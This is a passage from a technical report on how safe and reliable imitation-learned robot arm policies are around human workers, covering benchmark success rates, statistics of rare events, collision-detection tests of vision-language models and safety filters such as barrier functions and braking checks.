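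Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether twelve simulated manipulation tasks have the required stability. At each state, Goyal added an error to one action, usually about as large as the policy's typical prediction error, and measured whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank. Most measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the clear ones, growth was more common than decay, and clearly stable states were rare. At the median growth rate in human demonstrations, a deviation grows over 24 steps by about 24% when lifting a can and about 50% when fitting a square nut onto a peg. Most of the growth came early, so these rates would overstate the growth over a whole cycle.

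Having the policy make a new observation after every step seldom turned growing deviations into clearly shrinking ones. Goyal concludes that engineers can't expect ordinary demonstrations to teach a policy to correct deviations, and have to train this ability explicitly by exposing the policy to disturbances. The theorem about chunks still holds for systems that meet its assumption, but these results mean that an integrator can't assume the housing cell is one of them.

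Researchers also disagree about why chunks help. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, attribute most of the benefit to the demonstrators' memory. People act on things they remember, such as how long they have waited, while a typical policy receives only the last one or two camera images. A chunk lets the policy carry out a plan based on memory without having that memory itself. When the researchers replaced such demonstrators in four simulated benchmarks with automated ones that reacted only to the current state, the benefit of long chunks mostly disappeared. On a furniture task, collecting DAgger-style corrections changed the best chunk length much less. Their results on the tool-hanging task conflict with those of Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, and they suspect that the earlier experiment had too little training data or a demonstrator that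 failed too often.

The answer affects how quickly the arm can react to a person. Zeng and colleagues found that policies with a long enough memory performed best when they received a new image after every action. For the housing robot, doing this would cut the distance the arm can travel between images from 80 cm to about 10 cm. If compounding errors are the main problem instead, shorter chunks could make the arm more responsive but less accurate. The protective stop is needed in either case.

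### Situations that no demonstration contains

Even a policy that copied its demonstrations perfectly would have no example to follow in a situation they didn't include. Suppose the worker reaches under the housing to catch a loose screw once in 10,000 cycles on average. The chance that this happens at least once in 500 demonstrations is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. In production, at 1,920 cycles a day, it happens about once every five days, or 48 times in a year of 250 working days. To have a 95% chance of recording it at least once, the engineers would need about 30,000 demonstrations, which would take 250 hours at 30 seconds each. A single example among 30,000 might still have little influence on the policy.

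Engineers can estimate how much they have missed without knowing what it is. The method goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If N observations contain N₁ types that occur exactly once, the chance that the next observation belongs to a new type is about

P(new) ≈ N₁ / N

Leaving out each observation in turn shows why. The omitted observation's type is absent from the remaining data in N₁ of the N cases, because N₁ observations have a type that occurs only once.

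Suppose the engineers sort the 500 demonstrations by the worker's gloves, the position of the hand and the state of the bin, and ten combinations occur only once. The estimated chance that a production cycle has a combination missing from the demonstrations is then 10/500, or 2%, which is about 38 cycles a day. Most of these will be harmless, such as a blue glove with a half-empty bin. The estimate depends heavily on how finely the engineers divide the situations. If they sort only by "hand present" and "hand absent", both will probably occur many times and the estimate will be zero, but that doesn't mean the risk is zero.

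The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that the demonstrations are a random sample of the situations in production. They rarely are, because engineers often record them within a few days, with a few careful people and good lighting. Production logs are a better source. A month of logs from the housing cell covers around 40,000 cycles, and if new types of situation kept appearing in them, that would suggest that the training data are still far from complete.

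### Why dangerous situations are missing

Demonstrators deliberately leave dangerous events out of the data. No one demonstrates a crushed hand, and skilled demonstrators avoid coming close to causing one. If they always pass the worker's forearm at 10 cm, the data contain no example of what to do at 1 cm. The game data had the same gap because the planning program never stood close to an obstacle, but there the gap only lowered the score.

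Data preparation can widen the gap. MimicGen, a tool that generates new demonstrations by adapting human ones, keeps only the successful results. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) points out that most imitation learning doesn't account for failures at work. A more skilled demonstrator may therefore produce a policy that performs better in ordinary cycles but handles near misses less well.

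The Good-Turing estimator can't correct for demonstrators deliberately avoiding near misses, because it estimates only what a random sample has missed by chance. If near misses occur in one of every 1,000 production cycles, a random sample of 500 cycles has about a 39% chance of including at least one, but 500 careful demonstrations might have almost no chance.

### How many hours without harm are enough

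If the training data can't show that a policy is safe, a factory could try to show it by running the robot and counting harmful events. If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λt = ln 20 ≈ 3. After t hours without an event, one can therefore rule out a rate above 3/t with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

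Ruling out a rate above one harmful event per million hours takes about 3 million hours of operation without a harmful event. The table gives the corresponding times for the housing cell, which runs 4,000 hours a year.

| Rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Event-free hours needed | One cell | 100 identical cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 9 months | 2 working days |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 7.5 years | 19 working days |
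| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 75 years | 9 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 3,000,000 | 750 years | 7.5 years |

A rate of one per million hours is also the upper limit for PL d, but the two rates are comparable only in size. PL d limits dangerous failures of a safety function, whereas the harmful events in the table are injuries, or whatever contacts the factory chooses to count.

Even a policy whose true rate was half the limit, or one event in 2 million hours, would have only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without an event. After one event, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. The rule also assumes that the policy, the tasks and the workers' habits stay the same and that somebody notices every event. If engineers retrain the policy, the earlier hours no longer count directly, although they may still be informative if the change was small.

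The same arithmetic applies to trials. A hundred handovers without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 3%, which would still allow 58 failures a day in the housing cell. Mild events, such as light bumps or early releases, happen often enough to provide large samples, so a factory can learn much more about them in a few months than about injuries. Predicting injuries from bumps also requires assuming how often bumps lead to injuries, and a policy could reduce harmless contacts without making the rare serious ones less likely.

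### What additional data can repair

Broad pretraining mainly helps with unfamiliar appearances. A vision-language-action model trained on thousands of images of gloves may recognise a type that is missing from the factory's 500 demonstrations. That would remove many of the harmless novelties from the Good-Turing estimate. Pretraining doesn't supply the missing examples of accidents, because the larger datasets also consist mostly of things people chose to record. In their survey of contact-rich tasks, Zhang and colleagues say that the safety of these models lags because accurate contact data from failures and near misses are scarce. The models also still get force limits wrong, as well as where those limits apply and the tolerances involved.

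Staged near misses fill a gap that someone has already identified. The engineers could place an instrumented dummy hand between the housing and the product and demonstrate 50 times how the arm should back away. This would probably be the cheapest improvement to the housing policy. But a dummy hand doesn't flinch, and the data won't include a worker reaching under the part for a screw unless someone thought to stage it. Staged data can also make the policy too cautious. If the policy mistook 1% of ordinary handovers for a trapped hand, the arm would back away needlessly 19 times a day, while a real event that occurs once in 10,000 cycles would come up about every five days.

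Engineers can simulate large numbers of accidents without hurting anybody. A thousand simulated cells running at ten times normal speed would complete 3 million hours in 12.5 days. The rule of three would then apply to the simulated cell, and to the real one only as far as the two behave alike. They differ most in soft tissue, sudden contact and how people react to surprise, all of which affect injury risk. Timing can differ too. Zeng and colleagues note that in simulated experiments the physics usually pauses while the policy computes its next action. A real worker can keep moving during that time. Simulation is therefore more useful for finding failures, which engineers can check on the real robot, than for proving that there are none.

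Corrective data work well against a policy's frequent mistakes, such as drift and clumsy approaches, which show up within a few hours of supervised running. But an event that occurs once in 10,000 cycles has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 supervised cycles. Once the robot is in production, the factory can learn from each occurrence, but only after the robot has encountered it without relevant training, which is acceptable if the robot drops a screw but not if it traps someone's hand.

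Instead of adding data, engineers can try to keep the robot where its data are good. Ahmed and colleagues disturb the recorded paths, use synthetic images to find the surrounding positions where the goal is still visible and the policy can recognise it, and add a controller that steers the arm back when it is about to leave that region. On a real arm, this raised the success rate of a diffusion policy from 65–70% to about 85%. Their "execution guarantee" is only that the policy will do as well as it does under its best conditions, and it doesn't cover contact force. It also assumes that nothing hides the goal from the camera unless it did so in the demonstrations. During a handover, the worker's hand may block the camera's view in almost any cycle.

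## How reliably learned policies perform in controlled tests

The theory of imitation errors mostly describes worst cases. Trials measure how often policies fail in practice, and their results vary widely. The vision-language-action model π0.5 completed 93.6% of its attempts on one robot in one 2026 evaluation and 12.8% of its attempts in another. The tasks, robots and training all differed, so success rates are hard to interpret without those details.

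### Blind trials at Toyota Research Institute

Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute ran an unusually careful evaluation of large behaviour models, their term for policies pretrained on many tasks (*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, 2025). They pretrained the models on almost 1,700 hours of demonstrations and compared them with policies trained from scratch on a single task. All of them were diffusion policies that ran at ten steps a second and executed eight steps before planning again, the same timing as in the housing example.

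The researchers ran 1,800 trials on pairs of real robot arms and more than 47,000 in simulation. On the real robots, each policy had 50 trials per task and test condition. Operators recreated the same starting scenes for every policy by laying an image of the desired scene over the live camera view and moving the objects until they matched. They did not know which policy they were running, and the order was random. Other staff checked about 27% of the records and disagreed with the recorded outcome in 2.3% of cases.

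The table shows the results for two simple tasks. The confidence intervals are calculated from the number of trials. The last column counts only successes within the stricter time limit used in simulation.

| Task | Policy | Success in 50 trials | 95% confidence interval | Success within the stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a kiwi in the centre of the table | Single-task | 44% | 31–58% | 20% |
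| | Pretrained only | 20% | 11–33% | 4% |
| | Pretrained and fine-tuned | 82% | 69–90% | 70% |
| Turn a mug right side up | Single-task | 84% | 71–92% | 46% |
| | Pretrained only | 56% | 42–69% | 28% |
| | Pretrained and fine-tuned | 88% | 76–94% | 50% |

Pretraining made a large difference for the kiwi, which had only 49 demonstrations. For the mug, which had 490, the fine-tuned model beat the single-task policy by just two trials. Barreiros and colleagues point out that 50 trials generally leave an uncertainty interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide, so the results in many robotics papers may be statistical noise.

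The time limit affects the measured success rate almost as much as the policy does. Operators let the real robots make mistakes and try again, so many of the successes came late. In a factory with a 30-second cycle, some of these late successes would count as failures. A second attempt also adds movement that a worker beside the arm does not expect.

The researchers deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50%, so these rates do not show the best that a factory could achieve. The advantage of pretraining is better established. On a task of setting a breakfast tray, a pretrained model given 15% of the demonstrations got further than a single-task policy trained on all 229.

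### The 2026 comparisons of vision-language-action models

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language-action models on four types of robot in September and October 2026. They fine-tuned each model on 100 demonstrations per task, recorded on the same robot and at the same site as the tests. Each model then had 25 trials per task, with five tasks per robot. The highest average success rates were 82.4% on a low-cost arm, 84% on a Franka research arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot called YAM. No model completed any task on the fourth robot, a walking humanoid.

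π0.5 succeeded in 117 of 125 trials (93.6%). Pooling the five tasks gives a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 97%. A housing policy with a success rate in that range would fail about 60 to 230 times a day.

A model with a good average can also fail completely at one task. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in its holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker 88% of the time, although both models had learned from the same demonstrations. The models' rankings also differed from robot to robot, with an agreement score of 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. A factory therefore cannot rely on somebody else's ranking to identify the best model for its own arm.

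Learned policies performed far worse without fine-tuning on the task. Nguyen and colleagues made 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, and let the evaluators choose the tasks. No system exceeded 13% success in any task category. Across all systems, success fell from 30.7% on the tasks that people rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest. The researchers also let general-purpose AI models control the robots. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made somewhat more progress on the tasks, on average, than the specialised robot models they were compared with, but they also rarely finished.

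Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained much lower success rates in *RoboDojo*, even with training. They tested ten policies on 18 real tasks, with ten trials per task. The best policy was again π0.5, which succeeded in 23 of 180 trials (12.8%). Expert operators completed every task by controlling the same robots remotely, so the robots were physically capable of the work. The tasks were probably harder than those in RoboColosseum. Chen's team also trained one version of each policy per type of robot, whereas Nguyen's team fine-tuned on each task.

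A policy's success rate can depend more on the task than on the model. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), every policy moved pens successfully in 70–95% of trials, but none succeeded in more than 10% when sorting objects by colour.

### Assembly tasks and the length of a trial

Several of these evaluations include tasks that resemble industrial assembly. In the Toyota trials, one robot held a bicycle wheel, fitted a brake rotor and a lockring, and tightened the ring with a tool. After fine-tuning on 533 demonstrations, the pretrained model completed at least part of the job in every trial, while the single-task policy sometimes completed none of it. Partial completion is useful to researchers, but an assembly line needs the whole job done because a loose lockring is a defect.

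Insertion is difficult because the parts have to line up closely. When the robots in *RoboDojo* had to insert tubes, the best policies succeeded in one trial out of ten. In the benchmark's simulated precision tasks, the best policy reached 12% and the human operators 64%. *LM-X* (2026), written by the developers of the model it describes, reports a more favourable result. Across seven real tasks, one of them precision insertion, LM-X averaged 73.5%, compared with 50.7% and 36.4% for two other models. Its rates for individual tasks ranged from 40% to 90%, each based on 20 trials.

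Short trials also miss problems that build up over a shift. The longest task in the Toyota study takes up to three minutes, so 50 trials amount to at most two and a half hours of work, and an operator resets the scene before each one. In the housing cell, nobody resets the scene between 30-second cycles, so a housing that the gripper leaves crooked in the bin is still there in the next cycle. A camera that slips by a millimetre a day will eventually produce views that were not in the training data. The success rate in separate trials is therefore likely to be higher than that of a robot that runs for 16 hours.

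### Moved objects and changed surroundings

Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, examined LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark. In six of the ten tasks they studied, the object the robot has to pick up starts in the same place in all 50 standard trials. Those places are also within a few millimetres of the starting places in the training demonstrations, so a high score may show only that the model can repeat familiar movements.

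The researchers moved the object by 4 to 12 cm and left the rest of the scene unchanged. To ensure the new positions were feasible, they kept only those where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time.

| Model | Actions before the next observation | Success from standard positions | Success from moved positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 10 | 97.8% | 22.1% |
| π0.5 | 10 | 98.2% | 89.5% |
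| π0.5 | 50 | 85.7% | 40.2% |

When the two models execute the same number of actions between observations, their scores are almost equal on the standard test but 67 points apart on the moved objects. In one task, X-VLA went from succeeding in every trial to failing in every trial after a shift of 8 cm. The two rows for π0.5 are also relevant to the dispute about long action sequences. Executing 50 actions (2.5 seconds in this simulator) without a new image more than halved π0.5's success rate on moved objects. However, in a second simulator, every model tested did worst with its shortest sequence, so no single sequence length is best.

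Fine-tuning can make a policy worse at handling moved objects without lowering its score on the standard test. On one task, fine-tuning left π0.5's success rate at 100% with objects in their standard positions but cut it from 93.3% to 34.7% when the objects were moved. Ide and colleagues tried seven training methods on three tasks, and performance on moved objects fell in all 21 cases. The loss was much smaller, averaging 6.6 percentage points, when they trained on the benchmark's own human demonstrations of all ten tasks.

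These results are simulated, but the same mechanism could easily occur in the housing cell. Suppose engineers retrain the policy on 100 demonstrations in which a new bin always stands on the same mark on the bench. Tests with the bin on that mark may show no failures, but the weakness would appear when a worker nudged the bin by 8 cm. An acceptance test after retraining should therefore include positions missing from the new demonstrations.

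On real robots, the measured drops are sometimes smaller. *DAM-VLA* (2026) reports that its model's pick-and-place success rate fell from 91.4% in familiar scenes to 82.2% in unfamiliar ones. With 80 trials in total, those percentages correspond to 32 successes out of 35 and 37 out of 45. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −5 to 24 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no drop to a severe one.

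In the Toyota trials, success rates also fell on most tasks when the researchers changed the objects or moved the policy to another robot station. Pretraining helped most under such conditions. In simulation, the fine-tuned models clearly beat the single-task policies on 3 of 16 tasks in normal conditions and on 10 of 16 when the lighting, colours or camera positions changed. After the main trials, the team found that a coding error had wrongly scaled some of the pretraining data. Correcting it made little difference to the pretrained model in normal simulated conditions but improved its results on 4 of the 16 tasks in changed ones. A factory that tested only normal conditions could easily miss such an error.

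In all these tests, conditions changed but nobody tried to mislead the policy. Ordinary success rates do not measure resistance to deliberate attacks. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reviews such attacks, which can tamper with a model's training data or with the images and instructions it receives during operation.

### Recognising a collision from camera images

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, could in principle watch a robot and warn of an impending collision. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, by Wang, Xu and Huang, tested three such models in May 2026. It used 2,940 simulated episodes in which Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, follows a person through a home or moves objects in the same room as the person. The simulator recorded every contact,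 so the correct answers did not depend on human judgement.

The models received images from three moments in each clip. In the first test, they classified whether the robot was moving safely, had hit its surroundings or had hit the person. In the second, they predicted whether either kind of collision was about to happen. The warning time was up to about a second for collisions with objects and 0.17 to 0.67 seconds for collisions with people. Each test had 450 clips, divided equally among the three answers. Some of the safe clips were near misses, in which the robot came within 1.5 m of the person without touching anyone.

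The scores below are macro-F1 scores, where 100 is perfect. For each answer, the F1 score combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores over the three answers. In all four rows, the models and the human expert had colour images from the robot's camera, the person's viewpoint and two external cameras.

| Observer | Current state | Early warning | Near misses that caused a false alarm |
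|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2 | 47.5 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2 | 48.9 | 70% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46.3 | 40.8 | 34% |
| Human expert | 74.1 | 75.3 | 22% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved the best early-warning score of any model, 51.2, using colour-coded depth images. Across all types of input, the models recognised an average of 39% of the collisions with people and 21% of those with furniture or walls. Random guessing would get a third right. Wang and colleagues found that the models often described a nearby wall correctly but did not connect it with the position of the robot's body.

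False alarms would be a serious problem at a handover station, where the arm approaches a hand in every cycle. At GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate, the housing robot would stop needlessly about 1,420 times a day. Adding an overhead map of the room reduced Gemini Robotics-ER's false-alarm rate to 6%, but its score for recognising the current state fell to 24.2.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 on recordings of a real mobile robot moving among walking people. The recordings contained no collisions, so the model only had to distinguish safe distances from dangerously short ones. It was right in 52% of cases, about chance, and raised a false alarm in 10 of 12 near misses.

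These results do not carry over directly to a factory arm. The models received still images and no data about the robot's joints, the human comparison came from a single expert, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may do better. The models also only judged clips and did not control the robot, so the scores do not measure how often a learned policy would hit someone. The results are still a good reason not to replace a certified scanner with a general-purpose model.

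### Why task success is a poor measure of safety

None of the eight real tasks in the Toyota study or the 20 fine-tuning tasks in RoboColosseum involves handing something to a person. The policies moved mugs, drawers, towels and bicycle parts, so their success rates don't directly show what the policies would do with a person's hand in the way. To find out, the engineers of the housing cell would have to put an instrumented dummy hand in the arm's path and measure the contacts.

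Many failures are harmless. In one simulated Toyota task, the fine-tuned model succeeded in turning a cup upside down only 33.5% of the time, largely because the robot did not leave its starting position in 89 of 200 trials.

A success rate does not distinguish dangerous failures from harmless ones. Evaluators in RoboColosseum could stop any trial that risked damaging the robot or the objects, and they scored it as a failure. On one task, they abandoned the tests of two models for safety reasons, one after a single trial and the other after nine, and counted the remaining trials as failures. Both models scored 0%. G0.5 also scored 0% for closing a laptop, but in all 25 trials it had started to lower the lid and only failed to finish.

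A policy that succeeds more often can cause more contacts, because the robot can hit a worker's hand during a successful delivery. Suppose one policy delivers half of the housings and freezes in the other cycles, while a second delivers 99%, and each delivery carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hit. The first would cause about one hit a day and the second about two. The first would also need somebody to reach into the cell 960 times a day, so it would hardly be the safer choice overall. A reader could not infer either effect from the success rates alone.

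A safety test needs its own measurements. In their survey of contact-rich tasks, Zhang and colleagues define safe contact by limits on the size of the force, how fast it rises and its impulse, which is force added up over time. They also call for standard measures of force and of how often a robot violates its limits. For the housing robot, engineers would want to record at least the peak force on the dummy hand, how long contact lasted, how fast the arm was moving near the hand and whether the gripper let go too early. They could then compare the safety of two policies that deliver equally well.

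### What 50 or 200 trials can show about a rare event

If the engineers run the housing policy past the dummy hand 50 times and see no contact, they can be 95% confident only that the contact rate is no higher than 5.8%, by the exact version of the rule of three. The table also gives the figures for 200 trials with no contact and with one contact.

| Result | 95% confidence interval for the contact rate | Contacts a day at 1,920 handovers |
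|---|---|---|
| No contact in 50 trials | 0 to 5.8% | 0 to 112 |
| No contact in 200 trials | 0 to 1.5% | 0 to 29 |
| One contact in 200 trials | 0.013% to 2.8% | 0.24 to 53 |

After one contact in 200 trials, the engineers would not know whether to expect one contact every four days or 53 a day. Even if the arm touched the hand once in every 1,000 handovers, or about twice a day, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no contact in 200 trials.

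Comparing two policies takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a policy that makes contact once in 1,000 handovers from one that does so once in 2,000, the engineers would need about 47,000 handovers with each. That is more than 24 days of production per policy, so a small improvement in a rare event is almost impossible to detect in the laboratory. Small laboratory trials are better suited to finding common faults. If the arm hit the dummy hand in 5% of handovers, 50 trials would have a 92% chance of showing at least one hit.

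## Tests of safeguards placed around a learned policy

A few hundred trials can't show that a policy almost never hits a worker's hand, so researchers also test safeguards that restrict what the policy can do. A safety filter changes or blocks dangerous movements. A runtime monitor raises an alarm when a run starts to go wrong, and a recovery controller steers the arm back towards situations like those in the demonstrations. As a last resort, a person can take over.

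### How a filter changes an action

In its simplest form, a safety filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

minimise ‖u − u_π‖² subject to ∇h(x)·u ≥ −αh(x)

Here x is the position of the gripper, u_π is the velocity the policy proposes and u is the velocity the arm receives. The barrier function h is positive where the robot is safe and zero on the boundary of the safe region. Its gradient ∇h points in the direction of fastest increase in h, and ∇h·u is the rate at which h changes as the arm moves. The optimisation problem is a quadratic program because it minimises a quadratic function of u under a linear constraint.

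The constraint allows h to shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. If dh/dt ≥ −αh at every moment, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. A larger α lets the arm come closer before the filter acts. When the proposed velocity already meets the constraint, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the solution is

u = u_π + λ∇h, where λ = (−αh − ∇h·u_π) / ‖∇h‖²

The filter therefore adds just enough velocity away from the danger and leaves any sideways motion alone.

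Suppose the engineers of the housing cell want the gripper to stay 10 cm from the worker's hand until the handover begins. They set h to the distance minus 0.1 m and α to 2 per second. If the gripper is 30 cm away and heads straight for the hand at 1 m/s, h is 0.2 m and the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.4 m/s. The limit falls to 0.1 m/s at 15 cm and to zero at 10 cm. If the policy outputs a diagonal movement, the filter slows only the part of the motion directed at the hand, so the arm bends away from its planned path.

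This calculation assumes that the hand stays still. If the hand moves towards the gripper at 1.6 m/s from 30 cm away, the arm would have to retreat at 1.2 m/s to satisfy the constraint, which is faster than its working speed. The problem may then have no solution, and the filter needs a fallback such as braking as hard as possible. The simple model also assumes that the arm can change velocity instantly, so a filter for a real arm has to account for its limited acceleration.

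### Checking that the arm can still stop

Reachability checking starts from the stop. A movement may begin only if the software has already verified that the arm could brake before anyone reached it. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe such a system, called SARA shield. In its stricter mode, it repeats four steps in every control cycle:

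1. It converts the policy's action into an intended motion.
2. It takes one time step of that motion and adds a braking manoeuvre that ends in a full stop.
3. It calculates all the space each robot link could occupy until the stop, and all the space each part of the person's body could reach in the same time.
4. If the two never overlap, the arm carries out the one time step. Otherwise it follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

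The proof is by induction. The robot starts at rest, which is safe, and it takes each step only if it has a verified way to stop.

At 1 m/s, the housing robot needs 0.3 seconds and 15 cm to brake. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 48 cm in that time. Ignoring sensor delay and measurement error, the arm could keep its speed only while the hand was more than about 63 cm away. If the arm moved at 0.5 m/s, that distance would shrink to 28 cm. The calculation resembles the separation formula in ISO 10218, but the software repeats it for each body part many times a second, so the robot slows down only as much as necessary.

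A handover needs contact, so the shield also has a mode that allows it. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) used an early version that slowed the arm to 5 mm/s before any possible contact. At that speed, the arm takes four seconds to move the last 2 cm. The newer version permits contact if the robot link's kinetic energy is below a limit that depends on the body part and whether it is free or trapped. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments with sharp objects in which the impact speed at which serious skin injuries began was 5 to 20 times as high for a free hand as for a trapped one.

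To rule out trapping, the shield checks whether the person could reach a fixed surface such as the table, whether the gap between robot and surface could become narrower than the body part, and whether any point on the robot is moving towards the surface. It also checks for trapping between two robot links. In the housing cell, the worker often rests a hand on the product during the handover, so the stricter limit would apply for much of the final approach.

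### Braking along the policy's path

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) combined this shield with diffusion policies. Their filter, PACS, turns each sequence of predicted actions into a smooth path and then changes only the arm's speed along that path, slowing or stopping it when needed. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but not velocities, so slowing the arm does not in itself create a kind of input that is missing from the training data.

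The researchers tested the filter on a Franka arm in three tasks with 50 demonstrations each. In sorting, the robot put red blocks into a box while a person removed green ones. In the handover, it took a block from a person's moving hand. In feeding, it put a fork into a mouth, which in the scored trials was a hole in a printed face. Each row of the table describes 30 trials without the filter and 30 with it.

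| Task | Policy | Success without filter | Success with filter | Time in violation without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover | Diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover | SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding | Diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

Every run without the filter broke a safety constraint, and none of the 120 filtered runs did. A violation means the robot was moving too fast for the space a person could have reached, which is much more common than a collision. The 120 clean runs alone would still be compatible with violations in 2.5% of runs, but the proof gives a stronger guarantee if its assumptions hold.

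On the sorting task, a conventional barrier function also kept the arm away from the person, but the robot completed only 43% of the trials, compared with 80% for PACS. The paper reports this as a 37% improvement, although it is 37 percentage points. When the barrier function pushed the arm aside, the policy received images from positions that no demonstration contained and often failed to recover. The main side effect of safety filters is that a correction that prevents a collision also creates a distribution shift, which makes the policy's next actions less reliable.

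The gap was even wider in simulation, where the policy succeeded in 4% of runs with the barrier function and in 69–72% with PACS. However, the comparison included only one barrier function, and a version tuned to stay near the demonstrations might have done better. Converting the policy's commands into joint movements for PACS also lowered average success from 91% to 70% before the filter intervened at all, with most of the loss in one task that required precision. The claim that filtering barely affects performance is therefore true only relative to the 70% figure.

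An arm that never leaves its path can only wait while something blocks the way. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work. In the housing cell, a worker leaning on the bench could block the robot indefinitely, although waiting is one of the safer failures.

### Barrier functions built on ISO 10218

The separation rules in ISO 10218 can serve as a barrier function. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) defined this function, h, as the smallest distance there would be between person and robot if the robot began an emergency stop, minus a 25 cm margin. Their software predicts that distance from the person's measured speed and acceleration, assuming the acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes. They tested the filter on a ceiling-mounted UR10e that followed a preset path rather than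 a learned policy.

In a 15,000-second simulation, the robot repeated a pick-and-place route while the software replayed recorded human movements. The team compared two barrier controllers with a conventional speed limiter that assumes the person always approaches at constant speed.

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional speed limiter | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 63% |
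| Barrier function with limited deviation and adjustable speed | 789 | 93% |

The conventional limiter stopped the arm so often that one lap took about six minutes, compared with 19 seconds under the third controller. The second controller was the fastest, but it missed more than a third of its waypoints and swung into the person's workspace during evasive moves. The third controller missed 7% of its waypoints. If the housing robot missed its handover points at the same rate, about 136 handovers would fail each day.

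In a live test by Parma and colleagues, the arm was at times still moving towards the person when the predicted distance was already below the minimum. The person had sped up faster than the software predicted, and the arm could not reverse at once because its acceleration is limited. This result contradicts their conclusion that the approach "mathematically guarantees safety". The researchers suggest a larger margin, which would reduce the productivity gain.

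The software also has to finish its calculation within each 2-millisecond cycle. It failed to do so in 0.0004% of cycles and then repeated the previous command. Over a 16-hour day that would happen about 115 times. A single repetition matters little, since an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 2 mm in one cycle, but several in a row would matter. The average failure rate doesn't show whether failures cluster in difficult moments, such as when a person moves suddenly.

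### An imitation of a safe controller

In *Safely Imitating Predictive Control Policies for Real-Time Human-Aware Manipulator Motion Planning*, Nurbayeva and Rubagotti (2024) tested a nearly ideal case for finding out whether a policy trained on perfectly safe demonstrations needs a filter. Their demonstrator was a program that planned five seconds ahead and always respected the separation limits. They trained neural networks to imitate it because the networks compute an action faster.

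In an illustrated test on a real UR5 arm, the best network exceeded the permitted speed 33% of the time. In a second test, where the person worked closer to the robot than in any training data, it did so 41% of the time. With a filter that chose the permitted action closest to the network's own, the same network never broke the limits in either test, though it took longer to finish. Nobody stood beside the arm, because the team replayed recordings of people to the robot's software. The software therefore received their positions with the accuracy of a motion-capture studio.

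The filter had the same side effect as the barrier function in the sorting task. Some networks trained only on the planner's runs failed to reach their goal once the filter was on, probably because it moved the arm into positions absent from their training data. The networks trained with DAgger, which adds corrections for situations the learner reaches, did not have this problem. DAgger was easy to use here because a program supplied the corrections. For the housing policy, a person would have to supply them, and the robot's filter should be on during collection so that the data include its effects.

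### Avoiding a person and resuming the task

In *Interactive Diffusion Policy*, Son, Kang and colleagues (2026) allow the arm to leave its path and train it to return. They covered a Rainbow Robotics RB10 arm with sensors that detect nearby objects through changes in an electric field. A diffusion policy trained on 100 demonstrations proposes a target for the gripper. A second controller, RMPflow, combines that target with a push away from any object the sensors detect, and the push grows as the object approaches.

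The proximity sensors can detect objects that a depth camera misses at close range. With a depth camera, the arm hit an approaching object that the robot's own body had hidden from view, and it also hit a sheet of glass. With the proximity sensors, it avoided both. The sensors' distance error was about 2 cm, but the team measured it with a metal specimen. The response also depends on an object's size, shape, material and electrical grounding, so a gloved hand would need its own calibration.

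To help the robot resume its task, the software encodes each camera image as a list of numbers and finds the most similar image in the demonstrations. If the difference between the two exceeds a threshold, a learned model predicts where candidate actions would lead and steers the policy towards images like those in the demonstrations. The researchers placed the arm in eight positions it had reached while avoiding obstacles and ran ten trials from each. The policy finished the task in 25% of trials without help, 64% with a recovery model trained on the policy's ordinary errors, and 91% with one trained on recordings of real avoidance manoeuvres.

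Those percentages measure how often the robot resumed its work. For collision avoidance, the paper presents only example runs. In one, the arm stopped and stayed still until the trial ended because the obstacle remained within range. In others, an arm that swerved without recovery help hit the workspace or dropped the object it was carrying. The housing robot could likewise drop its 2 kg load on someone's foot while swerving to protect the worker's hand.

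### What the filters assume about people and loads

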